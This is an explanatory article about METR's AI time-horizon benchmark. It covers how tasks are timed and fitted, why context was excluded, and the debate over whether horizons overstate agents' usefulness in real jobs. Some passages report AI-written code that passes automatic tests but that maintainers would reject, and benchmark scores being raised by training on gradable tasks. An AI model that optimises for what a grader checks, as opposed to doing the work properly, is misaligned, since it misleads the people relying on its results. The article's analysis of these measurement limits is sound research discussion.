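# AI time horizons and work inside organizations: what a month-long horizon would and would not let an agent do

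## What a time horizon measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent's time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, expressed in human working time. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, read the results and try again. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, a fitted statistical curve gives it even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

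The resulting chart is among the best known in AI, but it does not directly show that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of an employee's work, or that one with a month-long horizon (about 167 working hours) can do a month's. The tasks behind the chart are self-contained, and the people whose times set the scale start with no knowledge of the project, whereas an employee draws on months or years of familiarity with the work, the colleagues and the aims. People disagree about how much this difference matters and whether it will last. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how METR measures time horizons.

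### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR begins with a collection of tasks, which originally numbered 170 and came from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues added the other 66 to place models as weak as GPT-2 (2019) on the same scale. These are single steps that take seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. In a 56-minute task, towards the middle of the range, the solver writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from examples.

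Next, skilled professionals, whom METR calls baseliners, do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. *Think Fast* (2026), a study that reuses part of HCAST, reports that 140 baseliners made 563 attempts across the whole benchmark. They work in the same computing environment as the agents and from the same instructions. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, pays bonuses for success and for beating other baseliners' times, and records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On RE-Bench, baseliners instead get a fixed eight hours and try to score as high as they can. METR's own staff did the tasks that take only seconds, because the usual setup adds several seconds to the measured time.

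METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful baseline attempts. If one baseliner finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would give two and a half. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast that METR chose this method because some people take many times longer than others, and it does not want the slowest to dominate the estimate.

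METR excludes failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since the people being timed often fail those tasks more than half the time. They excluded the failures anyway because many had little to do with difficulty. The pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving to a task where they expected to earn more. Researchers estimated the time for tasks that had no usable human time, including 21 of the original tasks.

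Then the agents try. Each agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's later practice), and a program scores every attempt. Some tasks yield a graded score, which METR converts to success or failure with a threshold that stands for human performance. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a given task, and t is the task's length in human time, already determined from the baseliners. Fitting the model to the agent's record of successes and failures gives h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so p = σ(0) = 1/2.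 The fit gives similar tasks less weight, with each task in a family of n counting for 1/√n.

Suppose the procedure returns h = 2 hours and β = 0.86 for some invented agent, using natural logarithms. The curve then gives:

| Human time for the task (t) | log h − log t | Predicted success (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 1.61 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 10 hours | −1.61 | 20% |

This agent's 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its two-hour 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If β were 2, an agent with the same two-hour horizon would succeed on 96% of 24-minute tasks and 4% of ten-hour tasks. An employer therefore can't tell from the 50% horizon alone how far to trust an agent with short tasks.

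A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

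### Long tasks, long runs and long jobs

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand. By this rule, a month of someone's employment is not necessarily a month-long task, since it might consist of eighty short tasks or a few long, overlapping ones.

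The horizon also doesn't indicate how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. In a January 2026 note for METR on common misreadings of his paper, Thomas Kwa described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The word "serial" matters for the reason the thousand mathematics problems illustrate.

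A time horizon is also specific to a kind of work. Kwa reported that when METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. An unqualified "twelve-hour horizon" nearly always means twelve hours of software, machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks.

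### Context, and why METR kept it out

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use on a task and that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Their example is a bug in a software package, where the package's maintainer has context that an equally good outside programmer lacks at first. The maintainer has seen earlier bugs in the same code and can guess at the cause. She knows the files, so she finds the fault quickly. She also knows what her organization cares about, so she can decide whether to apply a quick patch or do a more thorough repair.

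A low-context task is one where knowing the project helps little, because the instructions, supplied files and general expertise are enough. A high-context task is one that people who know the project do much faster, or much better, than equally skilled outsiders. METR built its suite from low-context tasks and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

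Suppose a maintainer fixes in 20 minutes a bug that would take an outsider two hours. On METR's scale this is a two-hour task. If an agent's success follows the outsider's time, an agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of fixing the bug, even though the work takes the maintainer only 20 minutes. In a small METR trial on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. METR therefore says that its task lengths probably overstate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in an ordinary job. A smaller bias runs the other way, because the people METR timed are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter.

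METR had several reasons to leave context out, and the one it gives most directly is fairness. An agent starts with the instructions and the files. If the baseliners had already spent a year on the project, the comparison would mix up what the agent can do with what it had been told. Self-contained tasks give both sides the same information at the start, and Kwa and colleagues had a person complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were enough.

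Scoring pushed in the same direction. A program can check whether code runs faster or whether a server responds correctly. It has a much harder time with the maintainer's last decision, patch or thorough repair, because the right answer depends on what the organization wants that month. Rein made the general point in the AXRP interview: a benchmark is far easier to run in fields where code can verify the output, and this is one reason METR concentrated on software. (Another is that METR worries most about risks that depend on software, cybersecurity and AI research skills.)

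Cost is another obstacle to measuring high-context work. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Kwa has called both writing tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and his team did only as much of each as a robust result required. New junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they know enough about an organization to contribute. Anyone building a high-context suite would have to pay each baseliner for those weeks on each project before timing began.

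The same choices removed other features of ordinary work. None of the original tasks involves cooperating with another person or agent. The surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and few tasks heavily penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far the tasks were from real work by scoring them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty, irreversible errors and real-time coordination. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in a workplace it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

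Very long horizons are hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa writes that there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction.

### Where measured horizons stand

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, reached 110 minutes. By January 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

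METR had too few long tasks. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, it needs plenty of tasks on which the agent fails, and the best models were failing on fewer of them. With Time Horizon 1.1, released that same month, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR and thinks its benchmarks are among the best available, declined to take the figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She noted that there are few long tasks and that the human completion times for these tasks are more often guesses than they are for shorter tasks.

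In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, attributes the vague wording to the fact that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The same day, METR put a notice on its chart that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Any figure above 16 hours from the 1.1 suite is therefore closer to a lower bound than a measurement.

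On November 20, 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported new evaluations of public models. The update adds tasks that are far longer or more open-ended than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful.

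The available figure for the new horizons is second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting a horizon of about one human work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a month-long horizon is about two doublings away, or a little over seven months at that pace. This estimate relies on a rounded number that has passed through two news outlets, and adding tasks does not by itself remove the difficulty of timing people on work this long.

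Time horizons are much shorter when measured on work inside companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about four hours, with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. In that data, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Missing context could explain the gap, but the companies' tasks are also messier than METR's, and an expert in a field may need far less time than METR's baseliners for the same work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization that published the study, and none met its standard for an employee.

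## The case that horizons overstate what an agent could do in a job

METR does not present its horizons as a measure of what an agent could do in a job. It says on its web page of measurements that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its reasons are that the baseliners lacked context, the tasks covered a narrow range, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can score.

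Critics think these admissions matter more than a list of caveats suggests. They argue that the people whose times set the scale were newcomers, that they were given tasks that were ready to solve, and that the tasks in a job are so entangled that an employer can rarely hand over one without the rest. The arguments are independent, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the other two.

### A scale set by newcomers

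Critics compare the baseliner to a new hire on the first day. She is skilled, but she has never seen the code and has no colleague to ask. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port. An employee settled in the job would have skipped much of this, but it all counts towards the length of the task.

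An agent that can do what a baseliner does in eight hours has not shown that it can do what an employee does in a day. Suppose people who know a project were ten times as fast as baseliners at tasks of every length. That speedup is within the range METR found on a few short tasks from its own code. Horizons would then have to double a little over three more times to make up the difference, which would take about two years at seven months per doubling.

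METR's remedy was to choose tasks on which context matters little. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the pseudonymous blogger tuesdaybornwhale objects that this makes the comparison fairer but less relevant, because most software development depends heavily on context and people get time to acquire it. Predicting when AI will automate programming jobs would require comparing agents with people who know the project, on tasks where that knowledge matters. tuesdaybornwhale concludes that METR has been measuring the wrong thing. That seems too strong a verdict on the whole project, because a test on which people and agents start with equally little context can still track how fast agents are improving. But it is close to METR's own position on what the horizon implies about jobs.

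### Tasks that arrive ready to solve

Kwa and colleagues describe an HCAST task as instructions, starting files and a scoring function. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the files are typically code, data and documentation. By the time a baseliner or an agent sees the task, someone has already decided that the problem is worth solving, gathered the material and defined how success is scored.

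In a job, defining a problem can take longer than solving it. An engineer might spend a morning reading customers' complaints to decide which fault matters most, then have to persuade another team to share the data she needs and agree with her manager on how much risk a quick repair is worth. A benchmark task would leave out this work, because it would specify the fault, the data and the target at the start.

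The table below lists the five differences METR gives between its tasks and real work, with examples of the parts of a working day that each one excludes.

| METR's tasks | Work that drops out |
|---|---|
| A program scores every result | Judging whether something is good enough, and for whom |
| Nobody else takes part | Asking, negotiating, delegating and competing |
| Resources are rarely scarce | Deciding how to spend a budget or a few costly trials |
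| A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt | Taking care over a payment or a deletion that nobody can undo |
| Little changes unless the solver changes it | Noticing that the priorities or a colleague's code have moved |

*The Length of Horizons*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that leaving this work out should make AI in particular look more capable than it is. To write an automatic test, a task's designer has to know in advance exactly what a solution looks like, and often how to tell a promising attempt from a poor one. Such problems are usually close to existing knowledge, so they tend to be easier than problems whose solution nobody can yet describe, though the essay allows for exceptions, including famous open questions in mathematics. An AI company can also train a model on anything a program can score until the model does well, so models improve most readily on the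 work that is easiest to turn into a benchmark.

Kwa accepts much of the point about training. In METR's *Time Horizon Limitations* (2026), his note on misreadings of the paper, he writes that AI companies can train on any task that can be graded automatically. He says a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, and he considers this hard to achieve.

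Chess shows how much a time horizon can overstate what a program could do in a job. The rules are fixed, the whole position is visible and nobody disputes the result. Anson Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) relays a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu in which a time horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s. Nobody would have inferred from this that a chess program could do a day's work in an office. The calculation also depends on a speculative conversion of chess ratings into thinking time.

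The agents' failures on METR's tasks also fit the argument. Kwa and colleagues found that models up to early 2025 struggled when they had no easy way to check an answer. They often failed to look for information they needed, even when it was easy to find. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. Newer models may no longer do this, since the models tested are all more than a year old.

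A more direct test is to replace the scoring program with people. METR did this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults and requests from open-source software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and decided whether to accept each one. METR did not tell them who had written each change, and mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes, so METR treated 68% as the top of the scale.

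Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the fault. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the gap is large but less sure of the exact values, because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

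The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The result is consistent with an earlier METR study of 18 tasks from two large projects, *METR research update: algorithmic vs holistic evaluation*. Agents in that study often wrote working code that nobody could use without further effort, because it had poor formatting, too few tests or low general quality.

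### What an agent would need to know to answer an email

Most emails take less than an hour to write. When Ho published his essay in May 2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more on METR's tasks and could draft a plausible email faster than any person. People were still writing their own. Ho, who was writing for the newsletter of Epoch AI, looked through messages he had received over the previous year and listed what would have prevented an AI from dealing with each kind:

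| Message | What the AI would not know |
|---|---|
| A possible job, with an invitation to talk | Whether he wants the job, and when he is free |
| A follow-up to a conversation about a project | What the two of them discussed |
| A request for feedback on a piece of work | Enough about the specific subject |
| A request for advice about Epoch's line of work | What doing such research is like, and how Epoch works on the inside |

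The message about a job contains only what the sender knows, perhaps the role and the pay. The answer depends on whether Ho is happy where he is and what he wants to do next, which the sender doesn't know. His schedule is easier to provide, since he could give the agent access to his calendar.

The follow-up, by contrast, leaves things out because both people were at the conversation and don't need to repeat it. People who work closely together can write very short messages, and an outsider learns the least from these. If nobody took notes on the conversation, even access to every file in the organization would not help the agent.

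Giving the requested feedback mostly takes expertise, which a more capable model might have without learning anything about Ho or Epoch. Advising an aspiring researcher would be harder, because the agent would need to know how people at Epoch choose projects, what they find difficult and which applicants tend to do well. It could read Epoch's publications, but staff learn most of this by working there.

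Ho thinks the AI in these examples lacks information about both the situation and his preferences. To automate his email completely, someone would have to set up systems that regularly recorded in-person conversations and deal with the resulting security and privacy problems. People would also have to get used to having much of their daily lives recorded. The agent would still need to learn how he likes to write and which opportunities interest him.

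A longer time horizon would not fix this. An agent that could finish a month-long software project would still not know what Ho had said over coffee. It could ask him, but explaining might take him as long as writing the five-minute email himself. Ho's four examples show how missing context can block a short task, but they come from one inbox and he doesn't estimate how common each kind of message is, so we can't tell from them how much office work is blocked this way.

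Answering an email also changes other tasks. If Ho agrees to a conversation about a job, he loses an hour on some other day, and he may want to answer the next recruiter differently. Lee makes the general point in Understanding AI: workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, and the goals can change while people are working on them. Ho illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately absurd argument. Any job consists of actions that take about a second, so an AI that could perform every one-second action ought to be able to run the whole economy. The argument fails because each action depends on what came before it, and because it is hard to work out which of thousands of small actions caused a failure at the end. (Economists who model jobs as bundles of tasks meet a similar problem.)

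In his note for METR, Kwa points out that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are all self-contained. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work an AI can take over. Even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to resolve.

### Whether messy work slows progress or only lowers scores

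For METR's messiness analysis, two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 messiness factors and added up the results. One factor applies if an agent could meet the stated conditions and still produce something useless, such as a small language model that scores well on accuracy but takes a minute to produce each word fragment. Another applies if it is hard to tell whether the agent's actions caused an effect, as when a computer network sometimes slows for unrelated reasons. Others include scarce resources and the need to seek out information.

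Kwa and colleagues then compared each task's success rate with the rate they would expect from its length alone. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If length alone predicted 60% success on a task, the expected rate with three more factors would be about 36%. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

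METR's main reply to its critics comes from the same analysis. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks. Agents did worse on the messier tasks throughout that period, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau.

Finding that horizons grow more slowly on real work would change forecasts much more than finding that they are too high by a fixed factor. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumes a doubling every 218 days. At that pace, a month-long horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. If the true horizon were only half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would slip by 4.8 years.

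Evidence from other kinds of work partly supports METR. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter than those for software but grew at similar rates. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, roughly a third of the pace on METR's own tasks. A commenter on Ho's essay suggested that progress would be slower on benchmarks closer to economic output. Kwa replied that he expected those benchmarks to be harder by a constant factor, with progress at similar rates.

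The messiness analysis cannot settle that disagreement, because even the messier half of its tasks is not very messy. The messiest task in the suite scores below the range of 9 to 15 factors that Kwa and colleagues gave for writing a good research paper. The penalty of 8 points per factor can't be extended to that range either. Going from the average of 3.2 factors to between 9 and 15 would lower the success rate by 47 to 96 points, so a task that starts at even odds would end up near zero or below it. Kwa and colleagues offer the straight-line fit only as a rough guide to the tasks they had.

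Readers of *The Length of Horizons* disagreed about this in the comments. One argued that messiness affects how well agents do at a given time but not the trend, since agents had improved on both the more and less messy halves of the tasks together. Another replied that METR's tasks were not messy enough to tell. The evidence favours the first reader within the range METR tested, but writing a research paper and much of what senior employees do fall outside that range.

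Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the messier half of the tasks is more realistic and that METR should have made the results on that half its headline. No model in the original analysis succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate, and the models are now old. The criticism is about the level of performance, so it does not rebut METR's reply about the rate of improvement.

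The 16 factors also cover the critics' arguments unevenly. Several deal with vague goals and missing tests, so they address whether tasks arrive ready to solve. None measures whether someone who knew the organization would do better, so similar progress on the two halves doesn't show whether newcomers are the right comparison. The factors for coordination and information-seeking are the closest to Ho's email problem, but no METR task required an agent to find out what a colleague wanted.

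The labels also have problems. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warn that the scores may work less well for models released much later. What looks messy to a person can also help an agent. In one experiment, they took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the folder and file names, and removed the name of the report from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%, apparently because it stopped searching for a name that did not quite match the right document.

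The maintainers' reviews are a separate check on the trend, and they slightly support the critics. METR found that the share of changes the maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. METR treats this as weak evidence.

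To measure how fast models are improving at very messy work, METR would need to have several generations of models attempt the same very messy tasks, with people judging the results each time. Until then, METR's original caution applies. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their checks do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work required to automate software engineers' jobs.

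## The case that agents will get the context they lack

Much of what an agent would need to answer Ho's emails is information that people can give it. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, made a forecast on this basis in an online comment soon after METR published its original study in March 2025. He praised the study and accepted its reasons for using low-context tasks. But he expected horizons to rise well above the seven-month trend, because agents lacked information that staff already had and that somebody would soon give them. He called this the context overhang.

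If he is right, organizations can give agents the context that critics say they lack. A horizon measured on self-contained tasks would then be a fair guide to what an agent could do once it had that context.

### The context overhang, step by step

Albanie starts by claiming that onboarding makes people much faster at high-context tasks. His evidence is a trial in which Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with METR's own maintainers. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster, which he summarizes as roughly ten times because the trial covered only five issues. He attributes most of the difference to learning that the maintainers had already done and the contractors had to do during the timed work. He also notes that METR had presumably hired people who were good at this sort of work. An agent could not close the part of the gap that comes from skill by reading the maintainers' files.

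Albanie then lists what staff see and agents usually don't: chat threads with other developers, plans and priorities, emails, transcripts of conversations, the history of commands on the same server, past edits, other bug reports, and the source code of every library the project uses. Agents rarely had this material, he says, because people keep it in formats that suit other people and because sharing it creates serious security problems. He guessed that firms would overcome both obstacles, because staff spend so much time with these messages and records that the material must contain a lot of useful information. That inference is a little shaky, since people also read messages because a colleague expects an answer, and an outsider may learn almost nothing from a two-line note that reminds an insider of a decision.

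Models can read the material far faster than people. If an email averages 100 words, 10,000 emails come to a million words, which would take a person about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A model can process that much text in minutes. Albanie concludes that agents with access would gain at least most of what staff gain from onboarding, and possibly more. He imagines an agent with intimate knowledge of 100 code repositories, 1,000 issue reports, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. He himself tends to stick with a second-best library or programming language because learning a better one would take too long, but an agent that already knew all the options could choose the best.

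This is the least secure step. Albanie argues that he sees no compelling reason why models couldn't use the information, but reading a record quickly is different from working out which parts of it matter. Experiments have since tested whether access helps. Size is also a problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Gal Bakal's *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on how Yahoo supplies its agents with company knowledge, puts the largest windows at millions of tokens, or word fragments. The 10,000 emails would take up more than a million tokens, and 100,000 chat threads of the same average length would take up ten times as many. The agent would have to search the material and select from it, or someone would have to train the model on it. Albanie expected such training to come later. He also expected diminishing returns once agents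 had the most useful sources, so he forecast a sharp rise in horizons followed by a smoother one.

The rest of the argument is that a trend fitted to low-context tasks would be too conservative. Many long and valuable tasks are high-context, so METR would have to include more of them as its tasks grew longer to keep the suite representative. Albanie concedes that the conclusion doesn't follow if the chart is meant only to forecast low-context tasks.

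It also matters whose time sets the scale. Suppose that knowing a project makes people ten times as fast, that an agent benefits just as much, and that the agent has a two-hour horizon on low-context tasks. On the project's high-context tasks, it would have even odds at these lengths:

| | Time a newcomer needs | Time an experienced employee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the project's context | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
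| Agent with the project's context | 20 hours | 2 hours |

METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers. By that measure, supplying context raises the agent's horizon from two hours to 20, which is more than three doublings and puts it far above the trend, as Albanie predicted. Measured by how long the tasks take an employee, the same change only brings the horizon up to two hours, the figure the low-context horizon had already suggested. An employer deciding what to hand over cares about the employee's time. By that measure, context would remove the overstatement that the critics complain of, without making the agent better than its headline number.

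### A forecast that came true without the context

Albanie backed his forecast with a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* would resolve to yes if, by 24 September 2025, a publicly available model had a horizon of at least 80 minutes by METR's method. That was twice the trend line's value of 40 minutes when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

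Claude 3.7 had scored 54 minutes, so the next model needed a score only about 50% higher. Commenters on the market disagreed about whether the trend line or Claude's score was the fairer starting point. The choice didn't affect the outcome, because doubling Claude's score would have required 108 minutes and GPT-5 passed two hours that August. Albanie reports that the market resolved in his favour based on METR's evaluation of o3.

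He was right that horizons would beat the trend, but METR had tested o3 on the same kind of self-contained tasks as before, and the market's terms didn't involve context. Later horizons were also measured on self-contained tasks, from that suite and an enlarged version of it. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, a doubling about every three and a half months. METR also found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 on the enlarged suite, against 165 days on the old one. Nobody had given these agents a company's emails or chat threads, so the faster growth can't have come from using up the context overhang. If Albanie's mechanism works, its effect is still to come and would appear only on tasks where context matters.

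Training is a more natural explanation. When o3's results came out, Kwa guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that AI companies can train on, but still every seven months on more realistic tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, likewise links the speed-up in horizon growth, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, to spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending is a sizable part of the total. *How to game the METR plot* notes that, according to public descriptions, many of the tasks in the range of a few hours were cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. None of this proves that training caused the rise, but unlike Albanie's explanation,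 each of these fits tasks that come with all the information needed.

Kwa's guess is also a problem for Albanie's argument. If progress is fastest where companies can train and score models automatically, agents' performance on realistic work could fall further behind the chart even as they gain access to more of an organization's records.

### Why a long task may leave time to learn

The context overhang closes only if somebody gives the agent the information it lacks. Another argument is that the agent could learn about the project during the task, which would require less help from the organization.

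The argument that agents will get the context they lack came up in reply to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay that tried to convert METR's trend into a date for useful automation. The essay used a factor of ten for missing context and another factor of five for raising the success rate from 50% to 80%. Together they make a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of about 40 months.

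A commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accepted the adjustment for reliability but not the one for context. METR's multiplier of 5 to 18 comes from applying months of accumulated knowledge to a task that takes perhaps ten minutes or an hour. He argued that the same ratio wouldn't hold for a month's work. If a job takes an experienced person a month, a newcomer might need two months, or six in a particularly tricky field. For a month-long task such as adding an optimization step to LLVM, a large toolkit for building compilers, he estimated that already having the context would speed up the work by a factor of two to four, or possibly not at all. The correction to the forecast would then be about one doubling, or seven months.

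The reasoning is easier to see with a simple formula. Let t be the time an experienced employee needs and ℓ the extra time a newcomer spends learning what the task requires. The context multiplier is then

(ℓ + t) / t = 1 + ℓ/t

If a one-hour task requires nine hours of learning, the multiplier is ten. If the same nine hours were enough for a month's work of 167 hours, the multiplier would be about 1.05. But longer tasks presumably require more learning, and Greenblatt's figures imply one to five months of learning for a month-long job in a high-context field. The multiplier therefore shrinks only if learning time grows more slowly than task length, and would stay at ten if both grew at the same rate.

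The essay agreed that the gap between newcomers and experienced people should narrow as tasks lengthen. It still argued for a large discount on the horizons of the time, which were between 50 minutes and an hour and a half, because people may not have had time to benefit from learning on tasks that short. It also noted that past progress looks better if the multiplier between an employee's time and a newcomer's shrinks. If learning always takes nine hours, a task that takes an employee one hour takes a newcomer 10, and a task that takes an employee 11 hours takes a newcomer 20. One doubling on METR's chart would then represent an elevenfold increase in the length of the tasks an employee could hand over.

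Greenblatt conceded that missing context would substantially reduce the usefulness of agents with horizons of 8 to 32 hours, so his argument depends on agents eventually working on tasks long enough to include their own onboarding. METR makes a related claim about an agent with a month-long horizon.

Another participant in the discussion disputed whether long self-contained tasks would show that an agent can do this. They described the system that METR's trend points to as "a programming savant" that could barely deal with colleagues or look for information it had not been given. Such a system could do a month of fully specified work and still be a poor intern, because an intern has to find out whom to ask. This objection addresses the weakest part of the argument, since the formula counts the hours a newcomer spends learning but assumes the newcomer knows how to learn.

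Greenblatt's argument also implies a smaller gain from context than Albanie suggests. If a newcomer takes only two to four times as long as an insider on a month-long task, providing all the context in advance saves at most a factor of two to four. That is one or two doublings, compared with more than three for Albanie's rough factor of ten. The context overhang would also matter most on short tasks, whereas Albanie expected context to matter more as tasks grew longer. Both could be right if longer tasks are more likely to require a lot of context, but those that do slow newcomers by a smaller factor.

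### Paying for onboarding once

A company has to onboard every engineer it hires, but it might need to prepare context for its agents only once. Suppose staff spend 200 hours writing up how a project works, and the company then runs an agent on that project 1,000 times. The preparation works out to 12 minutes of staff time per run. Companies can already give one handbook to many new hires, but each hire still needs weeks to absorb it, while an agent can read it at the start of each task.

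In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel goes much further and imagines a firm copying its best AI workers with their skills, judgement and tacit knowledge intact, and even whole teams that have worked well together. With the cost of training spread over thousands of copies, it could afford to teach each one every system and codebase the firm relies on. Copies could also pool what they learned on separate jobs. People can't copy or pool what they know this way, so they spend years teaching one another what a job requires, and the knowledge leaves with them when they go.

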